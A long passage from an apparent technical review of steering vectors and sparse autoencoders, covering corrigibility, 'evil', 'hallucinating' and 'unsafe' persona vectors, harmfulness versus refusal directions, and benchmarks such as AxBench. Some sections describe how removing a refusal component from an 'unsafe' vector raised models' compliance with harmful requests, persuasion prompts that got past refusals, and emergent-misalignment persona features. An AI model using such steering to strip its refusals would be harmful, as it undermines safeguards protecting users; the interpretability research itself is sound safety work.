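A vector extracted from one medium can work in another even when the two media's vectors point in different directions. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for far and near had a cosine of 0.03, no more than random directions might have. Yet the text vector had 85% of the image vector's effect on images, and the image vector had 96% of the text vector's effect on text. Nadaf found a similar mismatch between prompt wordings. After accounting for the task, the cosine between two vectors explained at most about an additional 1% of the variation in how well one worked in place of the other.

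Two nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if later layers respond to both. Steering with either one shows that it can cause the behaviour, but not that the model uses it to represent distance. A stricter test would remove the direction extracted from text while the model generates an image, and check whether the model can still place objects near or far.

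## Trait vectors taken apart: corrigibility, "evil" and "unsafe"

A vector's effect on a model's output doesn't show what the vector contains, so some researchers have tried to break vectors into their components with SAEs, which split an activation into a few named features. In early results, some of these features had nothing to do with the trait, and deleting them sometimes improved the steering. Vectors rebuilt from their features often steered much worse than the originals.

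In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024), Mayne, Yang and Mahdi looked for the reason. They made a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, from 340 two-answer questions with randomly assigned letters. They ran the vector through a public SAE for the same layer, and then did the same with a vector of zeros. These were the five strongest features in each case:

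| Rank | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | feature 4888 (95.0) | feature 4888 (89.1) |
| 2 | feature 15603 (36.3) | feature 15603 (35.9) |
| 3 | feature 12695 (22.6) | feature 7589 (19.8) |
| 4 | feature 7589 (18.9) | feature 15471 (11.8) |
| 5 | feature 2350 (11.4) | feature 2350 (10.7) |

A vector of zeros contains no features, so nearly everything in the first column comes from the SAE rather than from corrigibility.

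### The missing constant

In simplified form, an SAE computes the strength of a feature in an input x as

strength = max(0, e · x + c)

where e is the feature's encoder direction and c is an offset that the SAE learned in training. The offset matters because all activations share a constant part. Suppose that this part makes e · x about −86 in ordinary text. The SAE learns c = 86, which brings the total to zero and keeps the feature off.

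Suppose that e · x averages −80 on corrigible answers and −84 on the others. The feature's strengths are then 6 and 2, so the vector should contain 4 units of it. Subtracting the averages does give e · v = 4, but it also cancels the constant part. The SAE still adds its offset of 86, so it returns 90 instead of 4. For a vector of zeros, it returns 86.

Feature 4888 works like this, with an offset of 86.2. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, which makes the offset relatively larger, but lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying the example vector by ten gives 40 + 86 = 126, and the offset is still two thirds of the total.

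### The missing minus signs

A feature's weight in a difference of means can be negative. If a feature has an average strength of 0 in the positive examples and 5 in the negative ones, its weight is −5. An SAE can only return zero or more, so it returns 0, as if the feature were irrelevant. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt were stronger on the negative ones. One would expect about half, since the experimenter could have called either set positive. An SAE can therefore miss around half of the relevant features.

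The SAE can also return the wrong feature. Feature 14004 was strong on the negative prompts and absent from the positive ones. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either, but the two features' directions have a cosine of −0.82. If the vector were −5 units of feature 14004, its component along feature 3517 would be −5 × −0.82 = 4.1. Ignoring offsets, the SAE would give feature 3517 a strength of 4.1 and feature 14004 a strength of 0. An analyst would conclude that the vector adds feature 3517, when it actually removes feature 14004. The rebuilt vector would still point within 35 degrees of the original, so checking its direction might not catch the mistake.

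Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the feature strengths. In the first example, this gives 6 − 2 = 4. Each input is then an ordinary activation, and the result can be negative. But the SAE's errors enter the result twice. The researchers left testing this method to future work.

### The "evil" persona vector

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are differences of means for character traits. They avoid answer letters by having the model write whole replies. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the recipe and adapt it to models without chat training:

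1. Write five versions of an instruction to show the trait and five of an instruction to avoid it.
2. Combine them with 20 questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and have the model answer.
3. Have a second model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and drop answers that score too low.
4. Average the activations over all the words of each remaining answer, then take the difference of means between the "show" and "avoid" answers.

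The usual judge is GPT-4.1-mini. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues checked the judge's scores against human ratings. The paper extends Chen and colleagues' method to 53 traits in two models. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models rarely show unprompted, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

A judge that checks the answers can confirm that they are evil, but can't keep their vocabulary and tone out of the vector. The instruction strongly influences both. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the definition of "evil" begins with "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans" and goes on to malice, hatred and satisfaction in human pain. This describes a film villain better than an embezzler or an official who signs deportation orders as routine work, so a model that follows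 the instruction will probably write like a film villain.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives an idea of what such vectors contain. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models, here Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so that each of its 131,072 features has a direction in both. The paper compares three of Llama's persona vectors with these directions by cosine similarity. This involves no offset, so it avoids the first of Mayne's problems. Claude Opus 4.1 named the features based on texts that activated them. The table lists the five features closest to each vector.

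| "Evil" | "Hallucinating" | "Sycophantic" |
|---|---|---|
| Torture and sadistic violence (0.35) | Formal or technical style (0.26) | Emotional first-person language, narcissism (0.38) |
| Manipulation and exploitation (0.31) | Corporate or legal language (0.26) | Sarcasm and exaggerated claims (0.26) |
| Prompts meant to get around safety measures (0.27) | Numbered lists (0.26) | Informal blog writing (0.24) |
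| Dramatic prose with introspective monologues (0.27) | Colons and spaces in structured data (0.25) | Greetings and offers of help (0.24) |
| Fraud and illegal schemes (0.26) | Satirical news (0.24) | Formal business letters (0.23) |

Random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space typically have cosines of about 0.02, so these overlaps are not due to chance. But no single feature comes close to matching a whole vector. The torture feature, with a cosine of 0.35, accounts for only about an eighth of the "evil" vector's squared length. The ten closest features would account for 73% of it if they were at right angles to one another, but features for torture and violence surely overlap, so the true share is probably well below that. The list also includes only features that the vector adds. As with corrigibility, the vector may remove just as many, and those might be equally informative.

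The features in the "hallucinating" column match their label least. Only the satirical news feature has much to do with making things up, and the rest describe official-looking documents. This may be because the instruction in *Steering at the Source* was to fabricate details to appear knowledgeable, confident or authoritative, and a model can follow much of that instruction by writing formally. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested how well persona vectors predict the traits that a system prompt brings out. The hallucination vector explained only 34% of the variation, compared with 73% to 90% for traits such as empathy, formality and toxicity, and 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement. The paper attributes the low figure to the complexity of the behaviour, but a vector made largely of formal style would also predict hallucination poorly.

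Persona vectors for different traits also overlap. The feature for dramatic monologues is among the ten features closest to each of the "evil" and "hallucinating" vectors, and the crosscoder paper suggests that it may be a general feature for role-playing. If so, the recipe creates this confound. The positive instructions call for a character unlike the model's usual self, while the negative ones mostly call for something close to its normal behaviour, so the two sets differ in role-playing whatever the trait.

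Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw a related overlap in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The "evil" and "impolite" vectors changed in parallel during training, which suggests that the model represents the two traits in related ways. They are not the same direction, though, since the first stage of chat training reduced the effect of the "impolite" vector but not that of the "evil" vector. The effect of the "evil" vector dropped only when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers.

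### The experimenter's "evil" and the model's

An "evil" vector may represent some kinds of evil more than others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the answers behind their vector using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm from wounded pride, harm for an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout training, while harm for pleasure became more common early on. The vector therefore has little to do with harm done for an ideal. The researchers attribute this partly to their prompts, so it isn't necessarily how the model would divide the concept.

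They also elicited evil in three formats: a character description, a dialogue and a story. The three vectors brought out different facets of evil, but each one also steered the model's output in the other two formats. The story vector raised the evil score of dialogues by 25.5 points out of 100, and the dialogue vector raised it by 18.8, but individual answers varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. Vectors from very early in training still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with the final vector was only about 0.3.

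In an informal experiment, researchers compared the two versions of "evil" more directly by having a model explain its own "evil" vector. They steered Qwen2.5 7B with the vector and saved the replies. Then they added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers representing that word, until using it in a prompt produced similar replies. When they asked the model what the word meant, its explanations were mostly about existential dread and only a little about evil. With the same procedure, the explanations for the "sycophantic" vector were about something like warmth, and those for the "hallucinating" vector were about mysticism.

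A definition like this could be an accident of training the word, so they tested it by using ordinary prompts to make the model write replies that were dreadful but not evil. Activations on these replies lay about as far along the "evil" vector as activations on the steered replies, but the judge gave the dreadful replies an average evil score of 19 out of 100, against 93 for the steered ones. A detector based on this vector would therefore flag text that is gloomy but not evil. The result also fits the crosscoder paper's description of Llama's replies under the "evil" vector as dark and nihilistic.

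The "evil" vector is best read as a mix of evil and a gloomy, theatrical manner, which probably came from the villain that the model had to play. "Dread" would be too narrow a name for it, because replies that were evil but not dreadful also scored high along it, only slightly lower than the dreadful ones. When the researchers trained the new word on the original evil answers instead of the steered ones, the model described the word as plain evil, so some of the dread may come from how steering changes the model's writing.

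Similar material appears in work on emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared SAE features before and after such training and found several "misaligned persona" features, of which a toxic persona had the strongest effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the texts most closely tied to such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. So if a model's "evil" sounds like fiction, the cause may be its training data as much as the wording of the experimenter's instruction.

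### Sixteen parts of an "unsafe" vector

An SAE trained on ordinary activations is a poor fit for a vector of differences. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore trained one on differences, a method they call Steering Vector Dissection. For the "unsafe" vector, the positive examples were conversations rated most harmful in a safety data set, and the negative examples were those rated safe. A second vector contrasted biomedical questions and answers with general ones.

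They recorded the activation at every token of every response. For each positive activation, they found the most similar negative one in the same batch and subtracted it. An activation depends on both the current word and its context, so pairing similar activations should cancel much of the word's contribution and leave the difference in context. They then trained an SAE with only 16 features, about four active at a time, on these differences. The decoder has no offset, so the SAE rebuilds each difference purely as a sum of its 16 directions with non-negative weights.

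This deals with both of Mayne's problems. The SAE was trained on differences, where the constant part has already cancelled. If a feature is weaker in the positive examples, the SAE can represent that without a negative weight by learning a direction that points away from the feature. The plain difference of means is still much shorter than the training differences, so the researchers lengthened it before passing it through the SAE. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals and used 9 to 14 of the 16 directions.

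To name each direction, they steered the model with it on ten everyday instructions and had GPT-5.4 describe how the replies changed. Other judge models checked whether the description was relevant to the positive data and whether it fitted the model's steered replies to new instructions. A final panel removed duplicates. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, six parts of the "unsafe" vector survived:

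- statements that a request is illegal
- advice on avoiding detection
- disinformation and propaganda
- critical infrastructure
- breaking into computer systems
- grooming and controlling a victim

Critical infrastructure is a topic rather than a kind of harm. It probably appears in the vector because it comes up more often in the unsafe conversations than in the safe ones.

### Consistency against the plain vector

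If a direction represents one concept, adding it should have much the same effect whatever the prompt. To test this, the researchers steered the models on 128 instructions, and a judge named the main concept that each reply had gained. They embedded these names with a text-embedding model and averaged the cosine similarities between all pairs. A high average means that the names were similar.

They compared the SAE with two alternatives, naming and filtering the results in the same way. The first was singular value decomposition (SVD), an older method that finds directions at right angles to each other that together capture as much of the differences as possible. The second was a random sample of 16 individual differences.

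| Vector | Model and layer | Plain vector | SAE parts | SVD parts | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen, middle | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Biomedical | Qwen, later | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Biomedical | Llama, middle | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Biomedical | Llama, later | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, middle | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
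| Unsafe | Qwen, later | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Unsafe | Llama, middle | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Unsafe | Llama, later | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.39 | none survived |

The SAE parts beat the plain vector in seven of the eight rows. The biomedical vector in Qwen's later layer, which scored low, pushed replies towards mouse models, immune signalling and scientific studies, but also towards the fuel that cars burn in heavy traffic. One of its parts fairly reliably steered replies towards medical procedures such as catheterisation and drug dosing.

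The exception was the plain "unsafe" vector in Qwen's middle layer, which scored 0.50 because it mostly pushed replies towards cyberattacks. Its effect was consistent, but much narrower than unsafe behaviour in general.

Filtering explains some of the improvement. The filter keeps directions whose effects match their descriptions across many instructions, so those that pass must be fairly consistent. Random differences that passed also beat the plain vector in five of the seven rows where any passed. The SAE's clearer advantage is that it produced more usable directions, with 36 passing across the eight rows, compared with 13 random differences.

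### Rejection inside "unsafe"

In every model and layer, the SAE found at least one part of the "unsafe" vector that the judges classed as rejection, such as calling a request illegal or leaving out the requested details. A vector meant to point towards unsafe answers may include refusal because models have learned to refuse harmful requests. Reading a conversation with such a request may activate a model's refusal features even if the recorded answer complies. Refusal would then be stronger in the positive examples than in the negative ones, so it would remain after subtraction.

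This would explain why the plain vector was so ineffective. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that adding it left the models' compliance with harmful requests at or below the normal level in three of four settings. Without the rejection part, the vector clearly increased compliance in two settings and increased it little or not at all in the other two. The two parts seem to have had opposing effects, so the weak effect of the whole vector doesn't show that its parts were weak. Removing an unrelated part, such as critical infrastructure, for comparison would make the case stronger.

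*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion without an SAE. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a difference of means between the two kinds of request can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal. The researchers therefore looked at the exceptions, harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations on accepted harmful requests resembled those on other harmful requests at the last token of the request. They resembled those on other accepted requests at the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. The model seems to encode harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

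Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2, the difference of means for harmfulness at the first position had a cosine of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. By itself, this is weak evidence that the two directions encode different things, because they come from different positions and adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers devised a task in which the two should have opposite effects. They gave the model a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

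So the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals. The conclusion about the refusal direction is less certain, because "No" is also a word that can begin a refusal. A reader of the researchers' summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the name describes the direction's effect, which is to elicit words that mean refusal in the given context. The direction may therefore work partly by making certain words more likely, like the vector that seemed to repair logical reasoning. This effect could also hide some harmfulness in the direction, since the push towards "No" would outweigh a smaller push towards "Certainly".

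A detector based on the harmfulness signal can flag a dangerous request even when the model fails to refuse it. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, such a detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

### The model's units or the method's

The dissection's own results suggest that many of the parts depend on the method, because the number of parts changes with the size of the SAE. For the "unsafe" vector in Qwen's middle layer, an SAE with 16 features gave 7 usable parts, 32 gave 8, 64 gave 18 and 128 gave 33. With 64 features, "cyberattacks" had split into malware, denial-of-service attacks, software vulnerabilities and more. The results don't show which level of detail the model uses, and the researchers say they chose 16 features because that was enough for their claims and took less work to judge.

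SVD divides the same differences in another way. Its parts were more consistent than the SAE's in five of the eight rows, but they had different meanings. In Llama's later layer, the SAE's parts were disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while the only surviving SVD part was the word "online". We therefore can't use consistency to determine which division, if either, is the model's own.

Steering can't settle the question either, because vectors with different directions can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms this for five traits, but leaves open whether a preference for sparse solutions, which an SAE adds, would identify the right vector.

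The names of the parts are a separate problem, because judge models write the descriptions, check them, name the concepts in the consistency test and decide which parts are duplicates. If these models share a bias, such as summarising any mention of power grids as "critical infrastructure", it will appear at every stage and look like agreement. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to compare with, and they say they don't regard their decomposition as canonical.

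Some of the parts still seem to be more than products of the method. A second training run recovered the same broad families, including hacking, explosives, grooming and disinformation, although the number of parts and their exact boundaries changed. Rejection has the best support. It appeared in both SAE runs in three of the four settings, and removing it had the predicted effect in two of them. Zhao and colleagues also separated refusal from harmfulness without a dictionary of features or a judge to name them.

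Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction varies less. The same pattern appears in the dissection, where larger SAEs split harm into more topics. These models may not represent "unsafe" as a single unit. In that case, the difference of means averages over whatever kinds of harm the data set contains, and in Qwen's middle layer that average was mostly about cyberattacks.

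## Difference of means, probes and SAE features compared on hundreds of concepts

Any method may happen to suit a particular concept, so finding out which works best in general requires testing many concepts. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested more than a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Differences of means and linear probes were best at detecting concepts, prompting was by far the best way to steer, and SAE features did poorly at both. Several later papers argue, with some justification, that SAEs deserved better scores.

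### How AxBench makes its texts

The concepts are the labels of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, wrote the labels. A typical one is "error messages related to system calls and file operations". For each concept, the benchmark builds its texts in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or maths.
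2. GPT-4o mini answers 72 instructions of that genre and works the concept into each answer. These are the positive examples.
3. Gemma answers 72 instructions from all three genres, with no mention of the concept. These are the negative examples, and all concepts share them.
4. For testing only, GPT-4o mini also writes hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

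The hard negatives are useful because a direction for financial banks shouldn't respond to a river bank. But steps 2 and 3 introduce a confound, because one model wrote the positive examples and another wrote the negative ones. The difference of means should therefore contain GPT-4o mini's style minus Gemma's, and for a coding concept it should also contain code in general. Averaging the 500 vectors from one layer would show how much they have in common.

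This confound can also raise detection scores, because the test texts come from the same process. A detector of GPT-4o mini's style would rank every positive example above Gemma's answers but do no better than chance against the hard negatives. If half of the negatives were hard, it would score an AUC of 0.75 without detecting any concept.

### Scores on the two tasks

In the detection task, each method scores every token of a text, and the benchmark combines these into one score per text. Wu and colleagues report AUC and F1. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that were flagged. For one version of F1, they added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that about 1% of the texts contained it.

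In the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o mini gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength for each concept, and the other five give the final score.

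The benchmark also introduces a method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction per concept for both tasks at once. Training adjusts the direction so that activations point partly along it where the concept is present, and so that adding it to the activations makes the positive answers more likely.

The table gives averages over the four layers. The last column is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE feature, with ties counted as half.

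| Method | Detection, AUC | Detection, F1 with 1% positives | Steering, 0 to 2 | Wins against SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.75 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.69 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.28 | 0.165 | |
| SAE feature that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.73 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
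| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.48 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.53 | | |

A classifier that only counts words came within 0.03 of the best AUC. Most of these concepts are therefore easy to detect from vocabulary, or from patterns in GPT-4o mini's output. When positives are rare, the gap between this classifier and the best method is much wider, so Gemma's activations do add useful information. The difference of means also beat the probe at all four layers in that setting.

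The steering scores are low in absolute terms. An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1. Difference of means averaged 0.239, so at least three quarters of the answers it steered got a zero on at least one rating. For probes, the share was at least 90%. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741, still below prompting.

The advantage of difference of means over SAE features also depends on the layer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, difference of means scored 0.322 at layer 20, compared with 0.191 for SAE features. At layer 31 the scores were 0.158 and 0.140, and difference of means did better on only 52.2% of concepts.

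### Good detectors that steer badly

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. A probe direction is a filter, and its cosine with the difference of means can be around 0.3. In that case, steering with the probe direction takes a strength of 3.3 to move an activation one unit along the difference of means, and also moves it 3.2 units perpendicular to it. This probably makes the text less fluent before the concept appears.

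That can't be the only reason, because SAE features show the same mismatch between detection and steering, even though Wu and colleagues steered with the feature's decoder direction, which is a pattern rather than a filter. When they used the training texts to choose the feature that best separated positives from negatives, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

Steering also depends on how strongly the later layers respond to a direction. Training a probe and choosing an SAE feature by AUC both ignore this, so either method can produce a direction that barely affects the output. ReFT-r1's training rewards changes in the output, which is a likely reason for its much higher steering score.

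The confound in the texts could also explain the SAE result. The feature that best separates GPT-4o mini's answers from Gemma's may represent a writing style. Such a feature would detect well but steer the model towards that style instead of the concept.

### What the SAE labels do to the comparison

Taking the concepts from SAE labels helps SAEs in one respect, because every concept comes with a feature that is supposed to match it. A researcher who starts with a concept such as corrigibility may not find a matching feature.

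Taking the concepts from SAE feature labels also has a disadvantage for SAEs. Each label is a language model's guess at what a feature represents. If the guess is wrong, GPT-4o mini still writes positive examples that fit the label. The supervised methods then learn the labeled concept, but the SAE feature still represents something else, so the error lowers only the SAE's score.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that the SAE scores partly reflect this. Token-level concepts are also easy for a model to mention on request, which favours prompting. The ranking may therefore not hold for abstract traits such as sycophancy.

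For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the version without chat training, which could also have lowered the scores. But the steering scores were about the same in the larger model, where the SAE came from the chat version. Wu and colleagues also tried fixing a feature at a chosen strength, as many experiments do, instead of adding its direction. The average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088, so the steering method doesn't explain the result either.

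### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of features. A label describes the texts that activate a feature, which may have little to do with what the feature does to the model's output. They measure the effect directly:

1. Find the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most favours when the model's output layer is applied to it.
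2. Have the model continue a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly increased.
3. Take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among possible next tokens, and compute (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

The feature's output score is this result minus the value without steering, which is usually tiny. One feature at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. A feature at layer 22 that makes "hair" more likely has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fairly natural sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that mirror their input are common in the first half of the model, features that drive the output are common in the last third, and few features do both.

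Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering task on the larger model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Layer | AxBench's SAE score | Their score, all features | Their score, selected features | AxBench's difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.322 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.158 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the selected features with AxBench's published scores. Compared with the paper's own scores for all features, selection raised the result by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

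Arad and colleagues attribute their higher starting point to different instructions or an unstable judge. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged in a different order. Suppose one fluent answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings first, so both answers score 0 and the average is 0. Arad and colleagues first average each rating across answers, which gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, with a harmonic mean of 1.2. Their order can never give a lower score than AxBench's, and usually gives a higher one. Difference of means would probably score higher this way too, so the last column of the table is not a fair comparison.

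Selection also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, so the selected SAE score is an average over only the concepts that remain, while the difference-of-means score is an average over all 500. In a random sample of features, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60%.

The output score also favours features that make particular words more likely. This is fine for "hair", but a feature can promote a word without representing a concept, as the logic vector that promoted "contradiction" did.

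Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace the labels instead. They use posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post by topic, and check how well each feature predicts each tag. They keep pairs with a common enough tag and an output score above 0.001, then relabel the 50 best-matching features with their tags. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. This is good evidence that SAEs contain effective steering directions. But here, too, the concepts tested were chosen based on the features, so the result doesn't show that an SAE will have a good direction for a concept chosen in advance.

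Choosing only one feature may be part of the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled a probe direction tended to steer about equally well, which suggests the SAE had split one concept into several features.

Both replies to AxBench used the Gemma Scope SAEs from 2024. Better SAEs might give different results, but it is hard to tell which SAEs are better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six standard quality measures and found two unfit for use. One is meant to test whether an SAE can separate a concept from a confound. It trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, then deletes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much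 of the bias disappears. At some settings, this score got worse the longer the SAE trained.

The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit is the accuracy of classifiers trained on a few SAE features at a time, over 113 data sets. On one Gemma Scope SAE, classifiers were right 76.3% of the time with one feature and 80.0% with five, so a single feature often leaves out part of a concept.

### Instructions, sums and related languages

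In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) compared the two methods in Gemma 2 models on tasks that a program can check, such as answering in capital letters. AxBench depends on a judge model instead. Xie computed the difference of means between positive prompts, which included an instruction, such as to answer in capitals, and prompts without the instruction. For maths, the positive prompts contained eight worked examples in place of the instruction. To find an SAE feature, Xie listed the features that were most active at the end of the positive prompts, removed those that were also among the most active without the instruction, and tried the rest one at a time.

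The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K and SVAMP are collections of school maths problems.

| Task | No steering | Difference of means | Best SAE feature | Words added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, a data format | | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 ("JSON") |
| Lower case | 0 | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 (full instruction) |
| Capitals | 0 | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 (full instruction) |
| GSM8K, smaller model | 5.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 16.4 ("Since") |
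| GSM8K, larger model | 22.3 | 53.4 | 49.1 | 53.9 ("First") |
| SVAMP, larger model | 64.7 | 54.5 | 68.6 | 67.5 ("to") |

Neither method is better overall. In maths, both seem to work mainly by changing how the answer begins. Steering the larger model with its difference of means made answers start with "First". Putting "First" in the prompt helped about as much on GSM8K and did almost as much harm on SVAMP, where it gave an accuracy of 55.6%. The words "Since" and "to" reproduce the effects of the SAE features just as closely. These results make it hard to call either vector a direction for reasoning. Xie also tuned how fast the SAE steering fades during an answer, separately for GSM8K and SVAMP, so small leads for SAEs may come from the tuning.

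The features' labels did not reliably predict their effects. The best feature for capitals has a label about rules in user agreements, perhaps because legal text often uses capitals. The best one for lower case has a label about punctuation. Two of the three features that Xie picked for JSON have labels that mention JSON, but they reached only 43.9% and 25.6%.

The cosine between the difference-of-means vector and the SAE feature was 0.45 to 0.50 for the three formats, and 0.22 for maths in the smaller model. A single feature therefore accounts for at most a quarter of the vector's squared length for the formats, and about 5% for maths.

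Xie also compared the difference-of-means vectors with one another. The vectors for answering in Hindi and in Bengali had a cosine above 0.6, which Xie attributes to the closeness of the languages. Xie also says that most language pairs are above 0.45, but the figures Xie gives with this claim compare each language's vector with its own SAE feature, and only four of the eight are above 0.45.

The contrast set would make the vectors overlap even if the languages were unrelated, though related languages may well have similar vectors too. Every positive prompt contains an instruction to leave English and every negative prompt lacks one, so each vector should include "an instruction is present" and "not English" as well as the language. One SAE feature was among the five strongest for all ten languages when the prompt contained the instruction, and for none of them when it didn't. Xie discards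 this feature as irrelevant to the choice of language, which makes sense when picking an SAE feature, but it remains in every difference of means after the subtraction.

The vectors for the capitals and lower-case instructions had a cosine above 0.5, even though the instructions are opposites. Both instructions are for answers in English, and both concern the form of the answer. Subtracting the mean activation on capitals prompts from the mean on lower-case prompts would cancel what they share. For the instruction to answer in Hindi, the contrast set could be prompts for answers in German.

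### Filtering a vector through SAE features

An SAE can also help to clean up a difference of means. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, a different group from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal, do this before subtracting. They pass each example's activation through an SAE and rank the features by

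gap between the class averages / sum of the two class variances

They multiply the strengths of the top features by a factor m between 10 and 100, turn the result back into an activation, and compute the difference of means as usual. The SAE's reconstruction error goes back in, so the new vector is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (average strength in positives − average strength in negatives) d

where the sum runs over the selected features and d is each one's decoder direction. The method therefore removes nothing from v. It enlarges the selected features, which makes everything else a smaller share of the vector.

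Whether this helps depends on the ranking, as the earlier two-axis example shows. Suppose the SAE has one feature for each axis, m is 10, and only the top feature counts. The concept's rank score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Formality scores 2/(2.56 + 3.36) = 0.34, so the method enlarges the concept and gives (10, 2), which raises the cosine with the concept from 0.45 to 0.98. The formatting cue, however, scores 2/(0.1 + 0.1) = 10, so the method enlarges the cue instead and gives (1, 20), the same direction the probe found, with a cosine of 0.05. Like a probe, the filter works well against confounds that vary widely within each class, but not against consistent ones.

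Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three of the traits that Panickssery and colleagues had used and on three kinds of text. The table shows by how many percentage points steering raised the share of 50 answers that had the intended property.

| Concept | Llama 3.1 8B, plain | Llama 3.1 8B, filtered | Gemma 2 2B, plain | Gemma 2 2B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
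| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Myopia | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

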